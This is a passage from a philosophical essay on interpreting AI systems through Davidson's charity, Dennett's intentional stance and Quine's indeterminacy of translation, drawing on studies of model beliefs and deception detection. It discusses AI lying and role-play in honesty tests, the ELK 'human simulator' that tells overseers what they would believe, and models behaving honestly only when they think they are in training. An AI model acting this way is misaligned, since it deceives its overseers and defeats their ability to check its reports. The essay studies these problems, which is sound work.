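Davidson's theory yields goals in its last step, which depends on every step before it. A mistake about meaning in step 3 therefore becomes a mistake about what the speaker wants.

Jeffrey's theory also allows the same preferences to fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires. The preferences that gave Kurt a 1/4 chance of rain fit equally well with a chance of 0.4 and values of +1.875 and −1.25, as long as he ranks nothing below −5 on the original scale and the interpreter adjusts his other beliefs and values to match. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician whose theorem underlies Jeffrey's theory, showed that preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only if the values have no upper or lower limit. Davidson was confident that an interpreter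 who misidentified the preference relation would get "nothing intelligible" and so would notice. But both sets of beliefs and values are intelligible, so the interpreter couldn't use this test to tell which set Kurt has.

People also don't have the perfectly consistent preferences that the theory needs. Davidson, who ran experiments on decision-making early in his career, conceded that actual tests "seldom show perfect consistency", but added that they show few absurd departures from it. He also extended charity to values, holding that an interpreter can identify a disagreement about value only after finding that the other person shares many of the interpreter's own evaluations. This is a modest assumption to make about another human, but a much bigger one to make about an AI system.

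### Lewis, Grandy and Dennett

Davidson's principle of charity combines two requirements. The speaker's attitudes should fit together rationally, which he called coherence, and the speaker's basic beliefs about the surroundings should be about the things that cause them, which he called correspondence. Other philosophers divided the requirements of charity differently.

Lewis (1974) separated the requirements in his solution to the problem of Karl. The Rationalization Principle concerns only how Karl's attitudes lead to action. Lewis's version of charity requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his life history. The Principle of Truthfulness requires him mostly to assert what he believes. Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to build up simply from their parts, and Manifestation requires his beliefs normally to show in what he is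 disposed to say. The Triangle Principle links how his language expresses his attitudes to how ours does. Separating these requirements makes it easier to see which one has failed. When a language model writes a villain's speech, for example, it breaks Truthfulness, but that doesn't make it irrational or give it a villain's wants.

Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity* in 1973, after finding cases in which charity gives a speaker too much credit. In one, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter trying to make Paul right would take his belief to be about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes Paul to be wrong about the man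 in front of him, because anyone would have made that mistake. This interpreter tries to make the connections between Paul's beliefs, his desires and the world as similar as possible to our own, even when that means attributing a false belief to him. Lewis's phrase "in his place" brings him close to Grandy. Davidson also accepted that an interpreter should attribute errors that can be explained, so in practice he and Grandy differ in emphasis. Grandy's goal was similarity to us, which usually also makes the speaker's beliefs true.

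Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a strategy for predicting behaviour that doesn't require the thing being interpreted to speak. The predictor treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. For example, a chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can often predict its move by asking what move would be best. Dennett contrasted this strategy with the design stance, which relies on how a thing is meant to function, and the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics. In a passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he wrote that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". By this standard, a cat that waits at a mousehole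 has beliefs, and its desires need to resemble ours only as far as its needs do. Davidson disagreed, because he thought that only a creature with language could have beliefs.

### Can a speaker be mostly wrong?

Davidson also used charity to argue that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. If he was right, an interpreter of an AI system would have a guarantee that the system's picture of the world largely matches the truth. One version of the argument has four premises:

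1. What a speaker believes and means is what a fully informed interpreter would find the speaker to believe and mean.
2. An interpreter can find this out only by taking the speaker to agree with the interpreter about most things.
3. An interpreter who knew everything could interpret the speaker in the same way.
4. Everything that this interpreter believes is true.

It follows that the speaker agrees with an all-knowing interpreter about most things, and so is mostly right.

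The opening premise moves from how we find out about beliefs to what beliefs are. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces several of Davidson's larger conclusions to similar inferences, from what constrains a successful interpreter to what constrains belief itself. A critic can reply that the interpreter may be at fault when interpretation fails. Davidson accepted the consequence that animals without language have no beliefs, strictly speaking, which many people find harder to accept than the premise. With an AI system, accepting the premise has more serious practical consequences, because a system that no one can interpret can still steer towards an outcome.

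Grandy's party guest casts doubt on the claim that interpretation requires agreement. An interpreter can attribute a great deal of error if there is a good explanation for it. If a girl's captors had taught her an invented history and geography, we could understand her perfectly well, because we would know where her false beliefs came from. Davidson replied that she needs many true beliefs to have the false ones. To be wrong about who won a battle, for example, she must know what battles are, that people fight them and that they end. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to measure whether most of her beliefs are true, since anyone who believes that there are two cats in the room also believes that there are fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on without end.

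The all-knowing interpreter is the weakest part of the argument. If a speaker were wrong about nearly everything, an interpreter who used true beliefs as a guide would misread the speaker or give up. Assuming that the interpreter would succeed therefore presupposes that the speaker is mostly right, which the argument was supposed to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to regret the example and dropped it from his later work.

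Davidson relied instead on correspondence. If the most basic beliefs are about whatever normally causes them, then they can't be false as a rule. But a belief has many causes. When someone sees a lion, the lion causes the belief, but so do the light travelling from it and the firing of the optic nerve, and either of those would give the belief a different subject. Davidson picked out the right cause by *triangulation*. Two creatures watch the same thing and each other's reactions to it, and the nearest cause they share is the lion, since they have no light rays or nerve signals in common. For this to work, he added, the creatures "must be very much alike", because they have to group the same things together. We don't know whether an AI system groups things as we do. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that beliefs about things like lions and rain can't be false as a rule, so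 the system could still be wrong about any particular thing or have an unfamiliar goal.

### Charity as a prior

Quine's maxim compares two probabilities, that of a silly speaker and that of a bad translation. The whole of charity can be restated in this way with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(beliefs, goals | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

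The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the *likelihood* is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the agent had those beliefs and goals. Assuming that the agent is rational affects the likelihood, because a rational agent will probably act in ways that make sense given its beliefs and goals. The other factor is the *prior*, which is how probable that combination of beliefs and goals was before anyone saw the behaviour. A charitable interpreter gives a high prior to true beliefs and familiar wants.

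Suppose an agent walks past a full bowl of food and goes to an empty bowl further away. For simplicity, the agent wants either food or an empty bowl, and it believes either correctly that the near bowl is the full one or mistakenly that the far one is. The interpreter assigns a prior of 0.95 to wanting food and 0.9 to the true belief, and treats goal and belief as independent. The agent chooses the bowl that suits its goal and belief 98 per cent of the time and errs the other 2 per cent.

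| Wants | Believes | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | The truth | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.0171 | 11% |
| Food | Far bowl is full | 0.095 | 0.98 | 0.0931 | 60% |
| An empty bowl | The truth | 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.0441 | 29% |
| An empty bowl | Far bowl is full | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |

The best guess is that the agent is hungry but mistaken about where the food is. Before the walk, the interpreter thought the agent was most likely hungry and knew where the food was, but for that to be true now, the agent must have made a serious slip.

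If the agent had looked into both bowls first, a mistake about the food would be much less likely, so the interpreter would raise the prior for a true belief to 0.99. The chance that the agent wants an empty bowl would then rise to 63 per cent, and the chance that it is hungry and mistaken would fall to 12 per cent. This applies Grandy's principle, because the prior for an error now depends on what the agent could have known.

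The prior for food came from experience of animals. If the agent might equally well be a kitchen robot that collects dishes, both goals should start at 0.5, and the same walk after the same look makes it 97 per cent likely that the goal is an empty bowl. With an unfamiliar kind of agent, the conclusion can depend heavily on a prior that nobody has good grounds for choosing.

The formula also shows why assuming rationality isn't enough to fix an interpretation. Any behaviour is rational for an agent with a strong enough desire to behave that way, so some goal will always have a high likelihood. Only the prior counts against such goals. But the interpreter can give a prior only to hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the agent was attracted to the far bowl's colour, the table will leave out that goal even though its probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

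Davidson would not have accepted this as a full account of charity. In his view, an interpreter can withdraw any particular charitable attribution, but charity as a whole is a condition of treating something as having beliefs, and no evidence could count against it. In the Bayesian version, charity is an ordinary assumption about a kind of agent, and it could be wrong. The Bayesian version seems better to work with for AI systems, because we want to find out whether they share our beliefs and wants.

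### What interpretationists say about language models

Interpretationism lets us ask about a chatbot's goals without first deciding whether it is conscious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question in two: whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations. For action, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals explains them best. They find its behaviour in games suggestive, but conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Millière and Buckner stress the difficulty that a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. In Bayesian terms, if a model seems to pursue one goal under one phrasing and a different goal under another, no single goal makes its behaviour as a whole likely.

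*Language agents*, which combine a language model with a written memory and the means to act, look like easier cases because anyone can read what is in their memory. *AI Wellbeing* discusses one whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. For an interpretationist, whether the agent has this goal depends on whether the goal of holding a party makes good sense of what it goes on to do, so the written description isn't enough.

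Davidson set a stricter standard than Dennett. He rejected Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if its typed answers pass for a person's, because an interpreter can't tell from typed answers what in the shared world causes them. He thought words get their meaning from a history of interacting with things and other speakers. A model trained on human text has at best an indirect history of this kind, so a follower of Davidson can doubt that a chatbot means anything, even if Dennett's followers can already predict its behavior from its goals.

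Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which they call an interpretationist guide, is closer to Dennett, since it requires only that the attributed beliefs and desires predict a rational system's actions well enough. Taken alone, this requirement covers only the likelihood. It doesn't include a preference for true beliefs or familiar wants, so it gives no reason to choose between two combinations of beliefs and desires that predict equally well, as with the two robots and the glass.

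*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the part about belief into an experiment. Nine language models were given 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 separate questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They required that a higher number always make the corresponding action more likely, because otherwise one number could be made to fit any behaviour.

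To test the idea, they estimated the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The strongest models were also more consistent when the same choice was presented in different forms. For example, if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should act whenever the chance of a case is above 20 per cent. It should also accept a bet that wins four points or loses one whenever the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Weaker models often acted only at a higher chance when the question mentioned a bet, while the strongest mostly did not.

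A model's answers vary at random from one run to the next, which is partly why some philosophers have doubted that anyone can measure its confidence reliably. Smolin and Wilder's method treats each answer as a noisy measurement. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers combined. This is good evidence that those models act as if they had stable beliefs, at least in one-off decisions with two possible outcomes.

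It also matters whose beliefs these are, because "ChatGPT" could refer to the trained network, to one conversation with it, or to a character that it adopts. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times each, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Copies of one network therefore shared a good deal, but views could also differ from one conversation to another. An interpreter who pooled many conversations might attribute to the network an average view that appeared in none of them.

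Smolin and Wilder's experiment inferred the models' beliefs while largely holding their goals and the meanings of their words fixed. The researchers often stated the stakes in the prompts, such as the consequences of missing a case, so the answers could reveal little about the models' own goals. They also took "werewolf" and "kidney disease" to have their ordinary English meanings. Quine describes this as our usual practice with a neighbour, and it is probably safe for these words. To learn a model's goals from its behaviour, an interpreter would have to infer the stakes instead of stating them, and would need a way to detect when the model used a familiar word with a different meaning.

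## Where charity gives the wrong answer

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity assumes that there is a single speaker to understand, who says what they believe, reasons soundly, and has mostly true beliefs. Each assumption is false in some cases. The interpreter often gets no sign of this, because the principle tells them to choose whichever reading makes the answers look sensible.

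### Five months of invented names

The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon lived among the Yanomamö of the Amazon to record their family trees. The Yanomamö avoid speaking the names of important living people and of dead relatives, so his questions were rude as well as difficult. In *Yanomamo 3*, he describes how the people of one village, Bisaasi-teri, responded by inventing a false name for everybody and learning the names together.

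Chagnon checked each name with several informants and was pleased to see the inconsistencies disappear. If two people disagreed, someone explained that the man had two names. The person named usually looked annoyed when Chagnon said the name aloud, which reassured him that it was real. But many of the names were obscene. After five months he visited a village ten hours' walk away and happened to mention the Bisaasi-teri headman's wife by name. The whole village fell silent, stunned, and then roared with laughter. He had to throw away almost everything he had collected.

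Lewis's Principle of Truthfulness, that speakers mostly assert what they believe, didn't hold here. Chagnon had tested whether his informants were truthful by checking whether they agreed, but agreement is a good test only if informants answer independently. If five people each made up a name by picking independently and at random from 100 plausible ones, the chance that the other four would all match the first is 1 in 100 million, so agreement would almost rule out invention. But people who have rehearsed the same invented name will agree every time, so their agreement doesn't show that they are telling the truth.

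Chagnon switched to private interviews. His informants no longer knew what the others had told him, and they began to agree on the real names. He still had trouble learning the names of dead ancestors. One old man would look around nervously, grab Chagnon by the head and whisper a secret name, and Chagnon paid him four times the usual rate. Then Rerebawa, who had married into the village, fell out with his neighbours over a woman promised to him as a second wife. He gladly named his rivals' dead relatives, and he recognised the old man's names as those of dead people from a distant village. Only the names of living members of nuclear families proved correct. From then on, Chagnon chose informants partly because of their quarrels with others.

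A follower of Davidson can correctly reply that charity applies only to sentences people hold true, and the villagers didn't hold these sentences true. But the interpreter then has to know which assertions are sincere before charity can help. Chagnon could use ordinary conversation to uncover the lying because it seems to have been mostly about names. An AI system's false answers might not be confined to one subject. Copies of one model can also give the same false answer without conferring, a little like informants who have rehearsed.

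### Lies and mistakes in AI systems

Some researchers hope to build a detector that would reveal when an AI system is deceiving people. To test a detector, they need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must therefore already know something about what the system believes and wants.

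A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. One way to tell these cases apart is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Observers can also work out an animal's beliefs from what it wants, since they have a fair idea that it wants things like food or safety, but with a language model they are unsure of both its wants and its beliefs.

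One of Smith and colleagues' examples involves Google's model Gemma 3. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma gives a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But it often then explains that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which would be strange if it were trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for a letter. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to leave out the explanation. Without the explanation, the wrong letter could equally have been an honest mistake.

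A case is usually easy to label as deception when the model's chain of thought states an intention to deceive. But a collection of such cases can't show whether a detector would catch deception when the model didn't write down its intention. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to pick out statements the model takes to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such a probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it.

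Actions that contradict words are better evidence. If an AI agent reports that it has deleted a file and then opens the file, we have a reason, independent of anything else it says, to doubt the report. We get few chances to make this comparison with a model that only chats.

### Bad reasoning

People also break the rules of good reasoning in predictable ways. *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1983) cites research in which people compared a hospital with about 15 births a day to one with about 45. The participants thought an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at the smaller hospital. But if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 7 per cent at the large one.

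These people probably didn't know, or didn't apply, the rule that small samples vary more, though an interpreter determined to find them rational could suppose that they meant something unusual by "likely". Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never calling them irrational. They defend the middle one, which lets us judge people irrational only if we have evidence for an account of what they are doing instead. The hospital case meets this standard because many studies have found the same neglect of sample size.

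This rule is especially useful for inferring goals. Some defenders of rationality said that people who bet badly in experiments were trying to maximise their self-esteem or amusement instead of their winnings. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true but want independent evidence. Without it, the interpreter has invented a goal to make the person seem rational. Thagard and Nisbett concede that irrationality is harder to establish for choices than for inferences, because a hidden belief or desire might always justify a choice.

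Charity can lead an interpreter to mistake an AI system's reasoning error for a goal. Suppose a language model recommends a medical test whenever the chance of disease is above 20 per cent, but accepts an equivalent bet only above 40 per cent. A charitable interpreter might explain the difference by adding a dislike of gambling to the model's goals. But the interpreter should first present the same choice as a delivery schedule or an insurance policy. If the model acts at 20 per cent whenever the wording doesn't suggest gambling, a dislike of gambling is a serious possibility. If the threshold changes with every rewording, a reasoning error is more likely.

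Davidson could answer that we can identify the mistake about hospitals only because we assume the participants know what hospitals and births are. Thagard and Nisbett's evidence doesn't refute this. They also quote the philosopher Stephen Stich, who thought we can comfortably describe an error in terms of beliefs if we can imagine making it ourselves, but an AI system may make errors that no human would.

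### Twins, birds and the poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer of Sudan say twins are birds. An interpreter who followed Quine's maxim would suspect the translation. Evans-Pritchard kept it and explained that the Nuer associate both with Spirit and the sky. They don't expect twins to grow feathers, but the saying is more than a figure of speech. Adult twins avoid eating birds, and a family places a dead infant twin in a tree instead of burying it.

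The philosopher John Kekes used another Nuer saying to argue that people can break the laws of logic, but his argument depends on how we translate "is". As Thagard and Nisbett report, the Nuer affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. This is a contradiction if "is" means "is identical to", but English speakers also affirm that whales are mammals and deny that mammals are whales. Hegel is a clearer case. He wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, and he meant to challenge the principle that contradictions can't be true, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misinterpret him.

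The Zande oracle led to a longer argument. Among the Azande, another people Evans-Pritchard studied, a questioner gives poison to a chicken and asks the poison to kill it if, say, a certain man has committed adultery. The questioner then gives poison to a second chicken and asks the poison to spare it if the man is guilty, so a consistent oracle should kill one bird and spare the other. If both die, the Azande may say that someone gathered the wrong poison, broke a taboo or used witchcraft.

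In 1964 the philosopher Peter Winch argued that Evans-Pritchard was wrong to judge the oracle by scientific standards, because it plays a different role in Zande life than a hypothesis does in science. On this reading, the Azande have not made the mistake that a European sees in their practice. But they ask the oracle about practical matters, such as whether a journey will be safe, and change their plans based on the answer. That is hard to explain unless they think the oracle can tell them what will happen.

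Grandy's principle of humanity gives a better interpretation, which is that the oracle doesn't work but the Azande have understandable reasons to trust it. Most of us would probably trust it too if we had grown up watching sensible adults use it and had learned an explanation for each failure. Evans-Pritchard ran his household by it while he lived among the Azande and found it as satisfactory as any other method. The principle also helps us predict that after two dead chickens, the Azande will probably look for better poison before they give up on oracles.

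The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1982 that people can accept a statement as true, often on someone's authority, without fully working out what it says. A pupil who accepts that space is curved may be in this position, and we shouldn't expect the belief to affect her everyday behavior. A language model may repeat "I want to be helpful" in a similar way, so an interpreter needs to check whether the sentence has any connection to what the model does. The principle of humanity helps less here than with the Azande, because we can roughly imagine growing up in a Zande village but have little idea which errors we would make after training on trillions of words.

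### The human simulator

An AI system might also agree with us in every case we can check but still not report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of machinery that its owners can't operate. The AI's predictor takes a camera's view and a series of possible actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

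Replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera could also produce a video of a safe diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. The owners therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

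Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. But if the people who label the training cases get 10 out of 1,000 wrong, the simulator does better, because it matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990.

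Suppose someone steals the diamond and hides the theft with a faked video, and the reporter says that the diamond is still there. Its answer could have the ordinary meaning, or it could mean that a person who saw this video would think the diamond is there. Someone who knew about the theft would have a reason to choose the second reading, because it makes the reporter right every time. The owners don't know about the theft, and when they apply charity, they look for the reading that makes the reporter right given what they believe. They think the diamond is there, so the ordinary meaning seems to fit perfectly. If the reporter is simulating what they would think, it agrees with them even when they are wrong, so they never find a disagreement that would make them reconsider.

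Extra cameras and more careful labelling would help until the AI found plans that defeated them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that published the report, later offered prizes for better ideas. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, warned that searching for just any mapping from the AI's model of the world to ours might produce the human simulator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers varied more. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state only to pick at random among the situations that fit the video, so its answers vary without giving the owners any new information.

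*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Its example is an AI that reads weather measurements and must say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly grade those answers. An AI that has learned to say what its evaluators would accept can therefore do as well in training as one that reports its own best guess. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces the first kind of AI, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the network.

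Researchers are still trying both routes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and then, once it is deployed, asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This relies on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any it met in training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, plans to explain the workings of networks well enough to predict, for example, that a model will be truthful only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

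### Words that may mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words have no meaning to interpret. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes something in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. For the second premise, they argue that a model learns only which pieces of text tend to go together, and that it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both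 senses. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant's trail happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning* and accept that it can lead readers to true beliefs.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the numbers representing the word are the same for both senses only at the network's input. Later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" in a cricket report differ from those in a description of a cave. The model's internal states can therefore distinguish the two senses, though this doesn't prove that the model has intentions.

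Lederman and Mahowald had suggested, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, that a model's text could inherit meaning from its training text, much as a photocopy does from its original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people had used the same sentences in the same patterns but with different meanings, training would have produced an identical model. But a photocopier would also have made identical marks if the original's words had meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning.

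Lederman and Mahowald point out that new names are a harder problem for the inheritance view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and make up a new name for them. It described the life of "Marion Starlight", who was evidently Robespierre. Nobody had used the name for him before, so it had no such meaning to inherit. The name is easy to explain if the model intended it to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist can say that it did, as long as attributing beliefs and intentions to the model easily yields accurate predictions in many situations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require suitable internal states as well. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what an intention is, and experiments alone may not settle that.

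This dispute matters less for inferring goals. If an AI agent empties a bank account, the money is gone whether or not the agent's commands meant anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we can't treat a model's reports as testimony, but we can still study them as behaviour.

### One network, several characters

A language model can write a play in which a thief wants to steal a diamond and a guard wants to keep it safe. An interpreter who looked for one set of desires behind all the lines would conclude that the model wants the diamond both stolen and safe. When interpreters apply charity by looking for coherence, they assume that the lines express one speaker's attitudes.

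It can be hard to tell whether a model is playing a character. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty for language models, that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. Models in MASK scenarios almost always dropped the character when the researchers told them to stop role-playing and describe themselves. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that being told it was Qwen probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

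One solution is to interpret each character separately. But an interpreter who can add characters freely can make any output rational for one of them, just as an interpreter who can add goals freely can make any bet rational. An extra character is justified only if it helps to predict choices the interpreter hasn't seen. The characters may have no goal in common, but if they share one, it should affect their choices across very different roles. For example, if the thief, the guard and a cookery teacher all steered users towards the same product, that would be better evidence of a goal in the network than anything one character said about what it wants.

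### A default that evidence can override

An interpreter has to start with some charity, as Pike did, but should give it up when there is enough evidence against it. Some of that evidence must come from methods that don't assume the speaker is truthful, rational or right. Thagard and Nisbett mention the philosopher Colin McGinn's suggestion that we can learn something about people's beliefs, before assuming those beliefs are true, by observing how people interact with the things around them.

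How much evidence we need depends on the speaker and the subject. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' stated probabilities were a good guide to their other answers, while weak models' were significantly worse. So we can reasonably start with more trust in a strong model's estimate of a patient's risk of kidney disease, if nothing suggests it would gain from a false answer. A model's account of its own goals deserves less trust, because a model with a goal its developers would reject could have a reason to hide it.

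The new evidence also has to be independent of the old. Another copy of the model, or another person watching the same video, may repeat the original error. Rerebawa was useful to Chagnon because he had different reasons for speaking and his own knowledge of the distant village. The diamond's owners could open the vault and examine the stone. They would learn more by first staging a theft that the camera doesn't show. If the reporter then says the diamond is gone, it isn't simply simulating people who watch the video, but it could still be simulating people who watch the video and then open the vault.

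## Quine's argument that rival translations can fit all the evidence

The two readings of the reporter's answer about the diamond lead to different predictions when someone stages a theft. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that no evidence could decide between some rival readings. Two linguists could write complete manuals for translating the same language, and both manuals could fit everything its speakers would say in any circumstances, yet the manuals could contradict each other. Quine concluded that neither linguist would be mistaken, because there would be no fact about which manual was correct. This is his thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation*. If something similar holds for goals, then some questions about what an AI system wants have no answer, however much evidence we collect.

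### A rabbit runs past

Quine imagines *radical translation*, in which a linguist translates a wholly unknown language using only its speakers' observable behaviour. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions.

To use the answers, the linguist has to know which ones mean yes. Suppose speakers reply "evet" or "yok". The linguist repeats back what they have just said unprompted. If they usually respond with "evet", it probably means yes.

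Quine then defines a kind of meaning that depends only on these answers. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. Quine uses stimulations rather than the rabbit itself because a convincing dummy would prompt the same answer. A stimulation counts only if it prompts the answer. A speaker may agree all day that somebody is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in view, so the view doesn't prompt the answer. To show that the sight of a rabbit prompts assent to "Gavagai?", the linguist needs a speaker who says no, then sees a rabbit, then says yes.

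If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has translated the whole utterance, and Quine treats that translation as an ordinary hypothesis that could be right or wrong. But the linguist still doesn't know what the word *gavagai* refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit, a *rabbit stage* (a brief slice of a rabbit's life), and part of the *rabbit fusion* (the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits). Pointing can't show which of these the word refers to, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

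Quine thinks a linguist can always protect an odd translation of one expression by translating others oddly to match. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", so she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask the question, she must already have translated the expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who was talking about parts would also say yes.

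In practice, linguists take "gavagai" to mean a whole rabbit, because they expect people to have short words for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts this as a rule of thumb, but not as a law about how speakers behave. It may be closer to a law for human speakers than he allowed, given the evidence that learners assume new words name whole objects. Someone interpreting an AI system can't assume that the system shares this habit.

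### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*Underdetermination of theory* is the thesis that, in science generally, different theories can fit every possible observation. One physicist might hold that space is curved, and another that space is flat but forces bend every ruler and light ray so that it looks curved. Their measurements would always agree. This limits what physicists can know, but it doesn't show that space has no shape. Rival readings of a short inscription are an even milder problem, because more text might decide between them.

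*Inscrutability of reference* concerns what individual words refer to. A linguist can take "gavagai" to refer to rabbits, their parts or their stages. If the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation manual to fit, the same sentences are true on the same occasions, so the speaker is equally right or wrong under each reading.

Quine's third claim is that two manuals could translate the same whole sentence into English sentences that aren't even loosely equivalent, and that one translation might be true and the other false. Translations of "Gavagai" can't differ much in this way, because its use is so closely linked to what speakers can see, but translations can differ more as sentences get further from observation. Quine's example is "Neutrinos lack mass", which a translator could put into the speakers' language only by coining words or stretching the meanings of old ones.

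Inscrutability of reference is the easiest of these to demonstrate, but it matters least for inferring goals. Indeterminacy in translating whole sentences would matter much more, because we state goals in sentences, but Quine's argument for it is weaker.

### Swapping a cup for a bowl

Quine later argued for inscrutability without relying on the rabbit example. He used a *proxy function*, a rule that assigns each object a proxy, which may be the object itself, and never gives two objects the same proxy. The interpreter takes each name to refer to the proxy of the object it used to name, and each predicate to be true of the proxies of the objects it used to be true of.

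Suppose the world contains only a dirty cup, a dirty bowl and a clean lamp, in that order from left to right. Let the cup's proxy be the bowl, the bowl's proxy be the lamp, and the lamp's proxy be the cup.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" | the cup | the bowl |
| "Bowl" | the bowl | the lamp |
| "Lamp" | the lamp | the cup |
| "is dirty" | true of the cup and the bowl | true of the bowl and the lamp |
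| "is left of" | true of cup–bowl, cup–lamp, bowl–lamp | true of bowl–lamp, bowl–cup, lamp–cup |

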